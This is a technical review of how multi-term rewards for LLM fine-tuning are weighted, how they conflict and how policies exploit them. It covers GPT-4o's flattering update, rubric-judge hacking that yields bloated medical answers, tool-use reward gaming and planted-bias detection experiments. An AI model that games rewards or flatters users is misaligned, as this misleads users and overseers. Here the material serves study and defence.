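Training turns this constraint into a weight $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier. The policy trains on $r - \lambda c$, where $r$ is the reward and $c$ the cost, and after each step the algorithm adjusts $\lambda$ according to the measured average cost $\bar c$:

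$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \kappa\,(\bar c - \tau)\},$$

where $\kappa$ sets the speed of adjustment. For example, let the cost be the average probability that a completion contradicts its baseline answer, with a limit of 0.10. If $\lambda$ is 1, $\kappa$ is 2 and the measured average is 0.30, $\lambda$ rises to 1.4. If the average then falls to 0.06, $\lambda$ drops to 1.32. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives the general form, in which some terms have fixed weights and others have multipliers.

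A multiplier is still only a nominal weight. If a developer combines it with GRPO and every completion of a prompt violates the limit equally, the cost term doesn't vary within that group. The multiplier will keep rising without changing the update for that prompt.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticises multipliers because their guarantees hold only for an average over the policies produced during training, and averaging the parameters of large models is impractical. It proposes a fixed penalty on the amount by which the expected cost exceeds the limit. The penalty disappears below the limit, so the policy has no incentive to reduce the cost further. This avoids adjusting a multiplier during training, but the developer has to choose a penalty large enough to enforce the limit.

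A constraint can also stop a policy from pursuing a reward too far. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes constrained PPO, which adds such a constraint to PPO, the algorithm that GRPO simplifies. Developers first train policies to maximise the reward model's score and compare that score with a more trusted model's. They use the comparison to find a "proxy point", the score at which the policy should stop pursuing more reward. They then train a new policy to reach that score while staying close to the reference model.

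How quickly the multipliers adjust also matters. The original method used a smooth function to keep them between −1 and 1, but this left them high for too long after the policy had met its target. The 2025 paper clipped them to that range instead.

### Weights chosen for each prompt

The right trade-off can also differ between prompts. The five-term reward uses one formula for factual questions and another for subjective ones. Ranaldi and Pucci (2026), in *Learning Multilingual Agentic Policy to Control Sycophancy*, train a model to predict the weights from the prompt.

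Their policy begins each turn by choosing one of three actions: ask for clarification, go along with the user, or counter the user's belief. The reward for a conversation is

$$R = \eta\,\mathrm{acc} - \alpha\, n_{\mathrm{clarify}} - \beta\,\mathbb{1}[\text{neutral}]\; n_{\mathrm{counter}} - \gamma\,\mathbb{1}[\text{pressure}]\;\mathrm{agree}.$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}$ is accuracy where a reference answer exists, $n_{\mathrm{clarify}}$ and $n_{\mathrm{counter}}$ are the numbers of clarifying and countering actions, and $\mathrm{agree}$ measures agreement with the belief the user suggested. The reward penalizes countering only when the user applies no pressure and agreeing only when the user applies pressure.

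During training, Ranaldi and Pucci try many combinations of the four weights and include the weights in the policy's input. They sample several conversations for each combination, select the best, and train the policy to imitate it with supervised learning. A second model, the meta-policy, learns to predict which combination gave the best result for each prompt. When the system is used, the meta-policy sets the weights before the policy answers.

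The policy responds to the weights. On questions with false premises, Llama-3-8B first asked for clarification in 72% of cases when the penalties for clarification and agreement were both low. When the penalty for agreement was high, it first challenged the user in 68% of cases. When the penalty for clarification was high instead, it first agreed with the user in 62%.

The whole system also reduced sycophancy. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions, the share of answers that followed the user's misleading hint fell from 44% to 12% for Llama-3-8B, from 41% to 8% for Qwen3-8B and from 50% to 9% for Gemma3-12B. Llama's accuracy under misleading hints rose from 44.8% to 64.5%, compared with 61.4% after DPO. The other two models also scored 3 to 4 points higher than they did after DPO.

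These falls are hard to reconcile with another of their measures, the share of previously sycophantic answers that training corrected, which averaged only 53.7% for Llama and 29.8% for Gemma. A fall from 50% to 9% on the same questions would mean correcting at least 82% of those answers, so the two measures must be based on rather different sets of answers.

The main comparisons don't show that predicting the weights caused the improvement, because Ranaldi and Pucci compare the complete system with prompting and DPO, not with the same policy using one fixed set of weights. Their method of selecting weights could also introduce a bias. If the meta-policy learned which weights produced the highest reward, it would favour low penalties, because the same conversation scores higher when clarification and agreement are penalised less. They compare what they call the "incremental return", which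 may correct for this.

The prediction also depends on the user's wording, so phrasing a false claim in a way that the meta-policy associates with harmless agreement could reduce the penalty for agreeing with it. For high-stakes uses, Ranaldi and Pucci let the developer override the prediction and set fixed weights.

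## How terms conflict and how models exploit them

Reward terms that each work alone can still train a worse model when combined. A new term may outweigh an older one that was limiting some behaviour. The policy may earn reward from the terms that are easy to satisfy without improving on the hard one. Or all the terms may fail to detect the same fault, so the total reward doesn't discourage it.

### When a new term outweighs an old one

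On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, after which the model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and training data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

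OpenAI doesn't say how it combines the signals, but a made-up example with a weighted sum shows how this can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary term and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the primary term has a weight of 1 and the feedback term a weight of $w$, the candid answer leads by

$$0.2 - 0.5\,w,$$

which is negative once $w$ exceeds 0.4. The primary term still prefers candour exactly as much as before, but it no longer decides the outcome.

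According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial individually, but changes that are harmless alone can do harm together. In the same example, setting $w = 0.3$ reduces the candid answer's lead from 0.20 to 0.05. If a change to the training data also reduces the lead by 0.15, the candid answer stays ahead under either change alone, but the flattering answer leads by 0.10 when both are made.

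OpenAI's offline tests of the combined model looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. But none of its deployment tests measured sycophancy, and thumbs-up feedback was one of the metrics in its A/B tests. If users favour answers that agree with them, this feedback biases both the test and the reward towards agreement. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users liked it.

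This account is the company's own early assessment, and it includes no numbers or experiment that removes one change at a time. It suggests that the thumbs-up signal is a plausible cause of the sycophancy but doesn't show how much it contributed.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, ran a more controlled test of how a well-meant reward can favour agreement. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, they had a language model write one scoring guide that emphasised the value and another that prioritised its opposite. They then trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO for 1,000 steps under each of the 40 guides. The prompt for writing the guides didn't mention sycophancy, but the guide emphasising social harmony included an instruction to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

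They measured how often each model agreed with a claim that called for correction or qualification. The rate averaged 39.88% when the guide emphasised the value, 36.93% when it prioritised the opposite, and 37.89% under a neutral judge. The emphasised version was worse for all 20 values. The average gap between the emphasised and opposite versions grew from 0.34 percentage points at step 10 to 1.07 at step 250, 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at the end, so longer training might have widened it further.

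These effects are small, even though Bhattacharjee and colleagues deliberately chose values likely to favour sycophancy. When they picked 20 values at random, some raised sycophancy and others lowered it. The runs show that a criterion that sounds harmless can contain an incentive to agree. But the runs changed one judge's instructions rather than adding a second term to a reward, so they don't show how that incentive would interact with a term for truth.

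### Collecting the easy terms

A term can also be too easy relative to the others. Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TIER*, trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions by calling software tools, with up to six calls per question. A program checks all four terms of their reward:

| Term | Points | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 1 | The program can parse the calls |
| Schema | 3 | Tool names, parameters and data types match the specifications |
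| Execution | 1 | Every call runs without an error |
| Answer | 5 | The final output is correct |

The answer gets half the points because, when its weight was lower, the model learned to write valid calls that didn't answer the question. Kulkarni and colleagues then trained models without some of the terms, rescaling the total each time. The table shows accuracy on their test questions.

| Terms in the reward | All questions | One call | Two calls | Six calls |
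|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format, answer | 66.15% | 94.38% | 1.25% | 0% |
| Format, answer, execution | 63.58% | 87.29% | 12.63% | 0% |
| Format, answer, schema | 71.28% | 95.21% | 14.74% | 0% |
| All four | 98.57% | 99.38% | 97.89% | 90.00% |

Adding the execution term without the schema term made the model slightly worse overall. Kulkarni and colleagues read the training logs and found that the model was sending most questions to a few tools that rarely fail to run, which earned it the execution reward even though its answers were wrong.

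The large weight on correct answers couldn't prevent this on hard questions. If no completion in a group is correct, the answer term is zero for all of them and drops out of the advantage. Only the format and execution terms remain, so a call to an irrelevant tool earns 2 points if it runs, while a nearly correct call that crashes earns 1.

Kulkarni and colleagues say the schema term solves this by discriminating between calls, but their formula suggests a less direct explanation. A well-formed call to an irrelevant tool also gets full marks for schema, for a total of 5 points. A call to the right tool with one wrong parameter gets 3.75 if it then crashes, so the safe tool still scores higher. The schema term does, however, score a failed call with one mistake above a failed call with three. This probably teaches the model to write working calls, and once some of these produce the right answer,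 they score 10 points, more than calls to the safe tools.

In the maths experiments by Liu and colleagues, brevity was the easy term to satisfy, and rewarding it only in correct answers helped more than lowering its weight. Both of those rewards had only a few terms, whereas rubric-based RL gives every prompt its own checklist, often with dozens of criteria. A language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met.

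*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B this way on medical questions and evaluated it with two scores on HealthBench, a set of health conversations. Coverage measures how well an answer meets a detailed checklist of the kind used in training. Appropriateness measures whether the answer gets the main decision right, using separate criteria written by physicians and held out from training. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

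One user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in verbose text.

The team blame the weighted sum for the drop in appropriateness. A reminder to drink water can add as much reward as a correct decision about whether the patient needs emergency care, and the reminder is much easier to produce. They tested other explanations first. Answers that were 42% shorter were no more appropriate, so length alone wasn't the cause. A stronger KL penalty restored appropriateness only when it also stopped the model from learning. A model given supervised training on the same rubric data scored above the untrained model, so the data is unlikely to be the cause either.

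Their remedy starts by sorting the criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies or deciding where the patient should go. A group pays only if the answer meets all of its criteria. For a group with weight $w$ whose criteria the policy meets independently with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the expected payment is

$$w\,p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n.$$

Suppose a group worth 1 point has three criteria. The policy states the referral clearly 20% of the time, mentions fluids 50% of the time and names a warning sign 80% of the time. The table shows how much expected reward the policy gains by improving on one criterion.

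| Improvement | Gain under a sum | Gain under a group |
|---|---|---|
| Fluids, from 50% to 100% | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Referral, from 20% to 70% | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Summing the criteria rewards both improvements equally, whereas grouping them rewards the referral two and a half times as much. When the team grouped the criteria without changing their wording, about a third of the lost appropriateness returned.

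However, the grouping makes the reward sparser. In the example, an answer meets all three criteria only 8% of the time, so with the team's eight completions per prompt, about half of the GRPO groups would contain no success. The policy would learn nothing from this part of the checklist on those prompts. A sum would usually still distinguish between partial successes.

### Faults that no term penalises

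One problem in the sycophancy experiment affected all of its reward terms at once. In the first GRPO run by Mohsin and colleagues, the average completion fell below 60 tokens by step 400, and the KL divergence from the reference model rose to 0.74, compared with averages of 0.003 and 0.004 in two finished models.

Mohsin and colleagues explain that very short hedges all get similarly low rewards, so the reward spread within a group disappears and learning stops. This explains why a policy would stay in that state but not why it would reach it, because GRPO doesn't favour completions for having similar rewards. Short completions must have scored higher than longer ones at some point.

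The reward formulas suggest a reason. If the baseline is the premise of the entailment test, each extra claim can lower the score. A single sentence such as "Governments should not implement UBI" follows from the baseline answer against basic income. It would score close to the maximum on pressure resistance, context fidelity and position consistency, and would not incur the agreement penalty. None of the five terms rewards an answer for explaining anything. This is an inference from the formulas, but it fits the training curve, in which the reward rose and then collapsed.

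To fix the problem, Mohsin and colleagues added the multiplier with its 60-word floor, and their curves show a stable length afterwards. They also credit the supervised warm-up and a KL coefficient of 0.2, and elsewhere attribute the same KL value of 0.74 to lower coefficients. It therefore isn't clear how much each change contributed.

They claim that the floor keeps rewards different within each group, but this holds only if some completion reaches it. Suppose the four completions for a prompt have 58, 52, 47 and 40 words, all below the floor. The multiplier sets every reward to zero, so the 58-word completion gets no credit for coming close. The KL penalty still acts, but it pulls the policy towards a reference model that learned from answers of two or three sentences. A floor can therefore prevent collapse while the policy still writes some long answers, but it can't reverse a collapse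 that has already happened.

A graded penalty would avoid this. If each completion lost points equal to the fraction of the 60 words it was missing, the 58-word completion would lose 0.03 and the 40-word one 0.33, so GRPO could favour the longer one. The model might reach 60 words by padding, though.

With rubrics, the gap usually lets answers grow rather than shrink. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using GPT-OSS-120B, a fairly accurate judge, to score the checklists. Three stronger models from different companies then compared the trained model's medical answers with the untrained model's. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they saw the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

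The judges also rated five aspects of quality from 1 to 7:

| Aspect | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

Mahmoud and colleagues classified almost 13,000 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, had 90.2% of the total weight. Criteria that required the judge to check that a claim was true or that something was absent had 8.6%. After training, the model met 42.5% of the criteria for containing something, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of those for truth or absence, down from 51.6%.

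A doctor can list the facts a good answer should include but can't list every way an answer might be misleading, too long or irrelevant. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, because they didn't train a model on a checklist that gives errors more weight.

The team behind *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tried something close to that. Their full method, ProRubric, rewrites each group of criteria as one description and adds a failure clause, a condition that voids the group whatever else the answer contains. Delaying urgent care is one example. Before any training, they edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how each reward changed, in points:

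| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped criteria | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an extra item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Paraphrasing an answer changed the rewards by about 1 point, so differences of that size mean little. The large reward for naming items disappears when the criteria are grouped, while the penalty for a needless test depends mainly on the failure clause. This suggests that the weighted sum and the missing penalties both contribute to the problem. The last row is less reassuring because, under ProRubric, deleting the most important advice lowers the reward by 2.2 points, the same amount that naming an extra item adds.

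The training results also show only a partial repair.

| Qwen3-4B | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

ProRubric beats the weighted sum on both scores but remains 17 points below the untrained model on appropriateness. The team call this a trade-off, because the untrained model gives cautious answers that miss most of the detailed requirements. For a medical assistant, though, getting the main decision right less often seems a serious drawback, even if the answers are more detailed.

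### Several terms with one scorer

If five terms come from five independent scorers, their errors partly cancel. Suppose each term has a weight of 1 and an error with standard deviation $s$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$. The error in a total of $k$ terms then has a standard deviation of

$$s\,\sqrt{k + k(k-1)\rho}.$$

For five terms, this is $2.2s$ if the errors are independent, $3.9s$ if their correlation is 0.5 and $5s$ if they are identical. Sharing a scorer raises the correlation. In the five-term reward, one NLI classifier supplies everything except the hedge flag, and three of the terms use the same entailment score.

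Random errors are the smaller problem, because training pushes the policy toward errors that increase its reward. If the policy produces a phrase that the classifier mistakes for entailment, its outputs will seem to the designer to have improved in several ways.

Mohsin and colleagues respond to this objection with an ablation. They argue that if the policy were exploiting the classifier, removing any one term would worsen all their evaluation scores, but removing a term mostly worsened the corresponding score. This is reasonable evidence that the terms steer different behaviours, but it doesn't rule out exploitation. If three terms reward the same misleading phrase, a policy trained without one of them can still earn the reward from the other two. The evaluation scores wouldn't reveal this exploitation either, since they use the same classifier.

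Rubric rewards often use one scorer for the whole checklist. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, one model marked all the criteria for an answer in a single call. To measure exploitation, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier, and calculated the weighted share that all three stronger judges rejected.

| Training judge | Domain | Share rejected |
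|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | Stayed at 15–21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | Stayed at 19–28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, roughly two thirds of the apparent new progress was false. The judge had seemed usable before training. On the untrained model's medical answers, it agreed with the majority of the stronger judges on 82.9% of criteria and wrongly credited 10.3%. These rates have a different denominator from the two-thirds figure, so they aren't directly comparable with it, but a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how accurate it will be when a policy is trained against it.

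GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, so using a better scorer helps a great deal. But both judges made the same kinds of errors in nearly the same proportions. They credited criteria when the answer met only part of the requirement, implied the required point without stating it, or covered the right topic without making the claim. Using a different language model to score each term might therefore reduce shared errors less than a designer hopes.

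### How exploitation begins

In ordinary training, nobody knows the true quality of an answer, so it is hard to say when exploitation started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by planting a fault in the reward. In their environment, called CHERRL, one judge scores the answer normally and another looks for a particular feature, such as self-praise. The policy trains on

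$$J_{\mathrm{biased}} = J_{\mathrm{clean}} + \alpha\, b,$$

where $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is 0.5 in the main experiments. If 60% of answers have the feature, the two rewards differ by 0.30 on average.

The onset of exploitation is the first step at which this gap exceeds a threshold and the feature is common enough among the highest-scoring answers. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, Wang and colleagues use 12 pairs of thresholds and take the most frequent result.

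They trained Qwen3-4B with each of four planted biases on two datasets, one for instruction following and one for health questions. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bias, and the biased reward kept rising while the clean reward stalled or fell. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478. In the other two runs the policy never exploited the bias, perhaps because the rewarded feature was too rare in that kind of answer for the policy to discover that it raised the reward.

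The timing seems to depend on whether the feature tends to accompany good answers. Using only the first 60 steps, before exploitation had begun, Wang and colleagues divided the odds of seeing the feature in a successful answer by the odds of seeing it in an unsuccessful one. On the instruction dataset, the results were:

| Planted bias | Odds ratio | Onset |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
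| A particular format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |

On the health dataset, features with ratios of 1.02, 0.91 and 0.57 began to rise sharply at steps 68, 91 and 460. This is probably because training reinforces everything in a successful answer, including features that did not contribute to its success. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern suggests watching for faults that look like signs of a good answer. Length is a natural candidate in medical answers, because complete answers are usually longer.

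Once exploitation starts, its speed depends on how easily the model can produce the feature. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the required words every time but the required format only 66% of the time. Of the six biases, only the format bias spread slowly after it started.

Exploitation also damaged performance on the tasks themselves. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, a model trained on the clean reward scored 47.4, and one trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1. This kind of damage might not show up on a general benchmark. The model trained on the instruction dataset with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, a test of general chat quality, compared with 10.3 before training.

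A fixed bonus for one feature is much simpler than the biases of a real judge, which are subtle and mixed together. Wang and colleagues use the known onsets of exploitation to test a detector meant for more realistic conditions. The detector is a language-model agent that searches the training logs for signs of exploitation. It is given the step, prompt, answer and score, but not which part of the score is clean.

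### Does splitting a reward narrow the loopholes?

The usual argument for decomposition is that a policy can exploit one vague score more easily than several specific ones. TIER supports this. With two terms, the model failed on nearly every question that needed several calls, and with four it succeeded on at least 90% at every length. In ablations by Wu and colleagues, each term also limited a fault that the others allowed.

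By contrast, a medical checklist of 26 criteria is far more specific than an overall score, yet the policy still learned to write answers that strong judges considered worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that nearly 40% of the lost appropriateness came back when the judge read the same checklist but gave one score for the whole answer. ProRubric, a more elaborate remedy, gained 10.8 points, which is also just under 40% of the loss. Much of the loss therefore came from adding up separate verdicts.

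Differences in checking and weighting may explain why TIER and the rubrics gave conflicting results. A program checked TIER's terms, and half of the points depended on the correct final answer, so a model could never make up for a wrong answer by doing well elsewhere. In the medical checklists, a language model did the checking, and the most important decision was one criterion among many. Splitting a reward closes the loopholes that the designer anticipated, but it also creates small rewards that are easy to earn. These are harmless only if the policy can't earn a high total from them alone.

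The damage also varies by subject. Two judges working without a rubric preferred the untrained model's medical answers, but both preferred the trained model's writing and dialogue. Extra detail is more likely to hide a vital decision in advice about a sick child than in a story.

### Checks outside the reward

The easiest check is to log each term separately, along with its spread within groups and the average answer length. In TIER's failed run, such a log would show successful execution without a matching rise in correct answers. In the first sycophancy run, the falling length was visible well before step 400. A total reward can hide both patterns. However, logging the terms separately can only reveal conflicts between them, not a bias within one. If a judge gives higher scores to answers that praise themselves, the rise in its score looks like progress.

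Finding that kind of error requires a judge that plays no part in training, preferably from a different model family. After rubric training, the judge from the same family as the training reward passed answers on nearly half of the physicians' criteria where an outside judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, failed them, up from about a quarter before training. The judge should also compare some answers without seeing the rubric, since Mahmoud and colleagues' strong judges detected the decline only when they weren't using the checklist.

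Outside judges are expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs only the policy. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, sample ten answers to each prompt, and measure how likely the policy finds each answer with and without the rubric. The score is

$$\Delta = \mathrm{mean}\big[\,\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}\,\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. It is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to write by itself what it would write with the rubric in view. In all four main runs, $\Delta$ closely followed the stronger judges' rubric score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weaker judge, the training reward kept rising long after both had peaked. This makes $\Delta$ a useful signal for when to stop, but it can't reveal a fault in the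 rubric, because it measures only how well the policy has absorbed it.

One outside judge isn't enough either. When two judges compared science answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer in 1.2% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna chose it in 90.3%. Averaging can't settle a disagreement that large, so someone has to read the answers. OpenAI's expert testers had noticed something odd about GPT-4o before its release, and the company has since committed to blocking launches based on such impressions, even when the A/B tests look good.

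## What the five-term experiment shows

Mohsin and colleagues evaluated their reward mostly with NLI scores, the same kind of measurement that makes up nearly all of the reward. They also ran some other kinds of tests, which provide the best evidence that the training worked.

### Four metrics and a consistency rate

The main results use four metrics. The last column shows which reward term computes essentially the same thing.

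| Metric | What it measures | Better | Reward term |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSS (Pressure Sensitivity Score) | How strongly the answer under pressure contradicts the answer without it | Lower | $R_p$ |
| CFS (Context Faithfulness Score) | Whether the answer entails the baseline for its own passage | Higher | $R_c$ |
| PACF (Pressure-Amplified Context Flip) | How strongly the answers to the two passages contradict each other at one pressure level | Higher | None |
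| GAS (Generic Agreement Score) | Hedging, plus entailment of the user's opinion | Lower | $R_g$ |

An improvement in PSS, CFS or GAS on new questions shows that the policy learned the rewarded behavior and can apply it to unfamiliar topics, but the policy may still be exploiting the shared classifier.

A fifth measure, stance consistency, is easier to interpret. It is the share of pressured answers that take the same position as the answer without pressure.

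### Small gains on held-out questions

Mohsin and colleagues measured stance consistency on 119 question groups that they had kept out of training, which gives 714 pressured prompts per model.

| Model | Factual, before | Factual, after | Opinion, before | Opinion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | 0.981 | 0.988 | 0.947 | 0.969 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.986 | 0.990 | 0.960 | 0.975 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.963 | 0.976 | 0.937 | 0.961 |
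| Mistral-7B | 0.951 | 0.968 | 0.919 | 0.951 |
| Qwen3 | 0.984 | 0.985 | 0.965 | 0.978 |
| Llama-3 | 0.888 | 0.929 | 0.935 | 0.959 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.971 | 0.969 | 0.932 | 0.969 |
| Mean | 0.961 | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.966 |

The untrained models already kept their position about 95% of the time, so there was little room for improvement. The share of answers that changed position fell from 3.9% to 2.8% on factual questions and from 5.8% to 3.4% on opinion questions. The basic-income example, where an untrained model failed on all three opposing prompts, is far from typical.

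If half of the 714 prompts are factual, the mean factual gain is about four answers per model, and Llama-3 alone accounts for half of the total gain. The opinion result is more convincing because all seven models improved, by 1.3 to 3.7 points.

Mohsin and colleagues give no error bars for these figures, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues computed 95% intervals for their 40 GRPO runs. On a seven-point sycophancy scale, 39 of the 40 runs fell on the expected side of the neutral baseline, yet 38 of the intervals overlapped the baseline's own. When effects are small, a consistent direction over many runs is stronger evidence than a single run. The 13 improvements in 14 comparisons are therefore some evidence of an effect, although the seven models answered the same questions and so aren't independent tests.

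### Tables that disagree with each other

Mohsin and colleagues report the most detail for Llama-3.1, including its scores after each stage of training.

| Llama-3.1 | PSS | CFS | PACF | GAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.0297 | 0.0907 | 0.3000 | 0.000 |
| After the supervised warm-up | 0.1432 | 0.1042 | −0.7751 | 0.000 |
| After GRPO | 0.0312 | 0.1821 | 0.4214 | 0.000 |

The paper reports that PSS fell in every model, but here it finished slightly higher than it started. It also reports that the warm-up modestly improved PSS, but the warm-up made the score almost five times worse. Stance consistency on opinion questions under the strongest pressure also dropped after the warm-up, from 0.887 to 0.741, before GRPO raised it to 0.952. Much of GRPO's improvement therefore came from reversing damage done by the warm-up.

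GAS was zero at every stage, so the training can't have reduced it in this model. The zero is also strange, because correct answers often entail the user's opinion when the passage supports it, and GAS should therefore be well above zero.

Other figures for the same model contradict each other. Factual stance consistency rises at all three pressure levels, from 0.981, 0.969 and 0.953 to 0.987, 0.979 and 0.971. Yet the overall factual figure falls from 0.971 to 0.969, and an average can't fall when all of its parts rise. PSS similarly improves at each pressure level in one table but gets worse overall in another, which is possible only if the two tables cover different mixtures of prompts.

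The trained Llama-3.1 also has identical scores on factual and opinion questions, on all four metrics. Two different sets of prompts are very unlikely to produce that, so one row may be a copying mistake, or both may hold figures for the combined set. These look like errors in assembling the tables rather than in the training, but they are large enough to matter when the average factual gain is 1.2 points.

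### Two definitions of the same metric

A more serious problem with CFS and PACF is that the paper defines each twice. One appendix uses the definitions given above. Another defines CFS as how far a model's answer to one passage entails its answer to the opposite passage. High values are then bad, because they mean the model gives the same answer whatever the evidence. The same appendix defines PACF as the correlation between this version of CFS and the level of pressure.

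Mohsin and colleagues checked their metrics by feeding in prepared answers whose sycophancy they knew in advance:

| Prepared answers | PSS | CFS | PACF | GAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline answer | 0.0004 | 0.0013 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| The user's opinion, but only at the highest pressure | 0.0338 | 0.2502 | 0.7746 | 0.0000 |
| Always the user's opinion | 0.0752 | 0.7478 | 0.7735 | 0.0083 |

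Under the original definition, an answer identical to its baseline should have a CFS close to 1. Such an answer scored 0.0013, so this check must have used the alternative definition. Under that definition, a perfect model scores near zero on both CFS and PACF.

That would reverse the meaning of the training results. The increases in Llama-3.1's CFS, from 0.0907 to 0.1821, and PACF, from 0.30 to 0.42, would both be deteriorations. The negative PACF after the warm-up suggests that the results used the alternative definition, at least for PACF, because a correlation can be negative but a contradiction score is a probability and can't be.

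The other two metrics also give implausible scores in this check. Answers that always repeat the user's opinion have a GAS of only 0.0083, although the formula should give them a score near 1. Their PSS of 0.0752 is about half that of Llama-3.1 after the warm-up, which would make the warmed-up model more sycophantic than a program that always agrees. The check confirmed the expected order of the prepared answers, but it doesn't show that a given difference in scores between two real models means one is less sycophantic.

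### What the ablations can show

Mohsin and colleagues also removed one part of the training at a time. The table shows how each metric changed on Llama-3.1 relative to the full five-term reward.

| Removed | PSS | CFS | PACF | GAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R_p$, pressure resistance | +0.123 | −0.007 | −0.013 | +0.007 |
| $R_c$, context fidelity | +0.017 | −0.089 | −0.009 | 0.000 |
| $R_{\mathrm{pos}}$, position consistency | +0.006 | −0.011 | −0.178 | 0.000 |
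| $R_g$, agreement suppression | +0.003 | +0.001 | −0.003 | +0.287 |
| $R_q$, factual correctness | +0.009 | −0.030 | −0.004 | 0.000 |
| Supervised warm-up | +0.087 | −0.098 | −0.220 | +0.093 |

Removing a reward term mostly hurt one metric and left the others nearly unchanged. Mohsin and colleagues conclude that the terms govern independent dimensions of behaviour. In three of the rows, though, the metric that got worse measures the same thing as the removed term. For example, a rise in GAS is expected when training stops rewarding low GAS.

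The row for $R_q$ is more revealing because $R_q$ and $R_c$ have the same formula. The two terms also enforce the same comparison, and the patterns produced by removing them look alike. Removing $R_q$ moved PSS, CFS and PACF in the same direction as removing $R_c$, by between a third and a half as much. Mohsin and colleagues argue instead that the patterns differed, and conclude that the comparison being enforced matters more than the NLI calculation.

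Position consistency isn't a separate dimension either, because it equals $R_p + R_c$ minus a constant. A developer could delete $R_{\mathrm{pos}}$, add its weight to those of $R_p$ and $R_c$ on the same prompts, and get the same advantages. Because the ablation deleted the term without raising those weights, it changed the balance between contradiction, entailment and agreement, and its result shows only that this balance matters.

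The 42% fall in PACF after $R_{\mathrm{pos}}$ was removed remains odd, because the reward kept all of its measurements and standardisation within the group keeps the update from shrinking. The weight on $R_{\mathrm{pos}}$ may have been very large, or the difference may be chance variation between training runs. Because PACF is defined in two ways, it is also hard to tell which quantity fell.

The table does support the more modest claim that a developer can probably adjust contradiction, entailment and agreement fairly independently. $R_g$ is the only term that measures hedging and agreement with the user's opinion, and removing it raised GAS sharply but changed no other metric by more than 0.003. Removing $R_p$ made PSS about five times worse but lowered CFS by only 4%. A better ablation would remove one of the three measurements completely, keep the others in fixed proportion, and repeat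 each run with several random seeds.

The warm-up mattered at least as much as most of the reward terms. It made the model worse when used alone, but GRPO without it had the lowest CFS and PACF in the table.

### No run with a single score

Mohsin and colleagues didn't train the same models on the same data with one undivided score, so their experiment can't show that splitting the reward helped. They argue instead on theoretical grounds that a reward model that favours agreement gives a sycophantic answer about the same score as a correct one, so the two get nearly equal advantages and the policy doesn't learn to prefer the correct answer.

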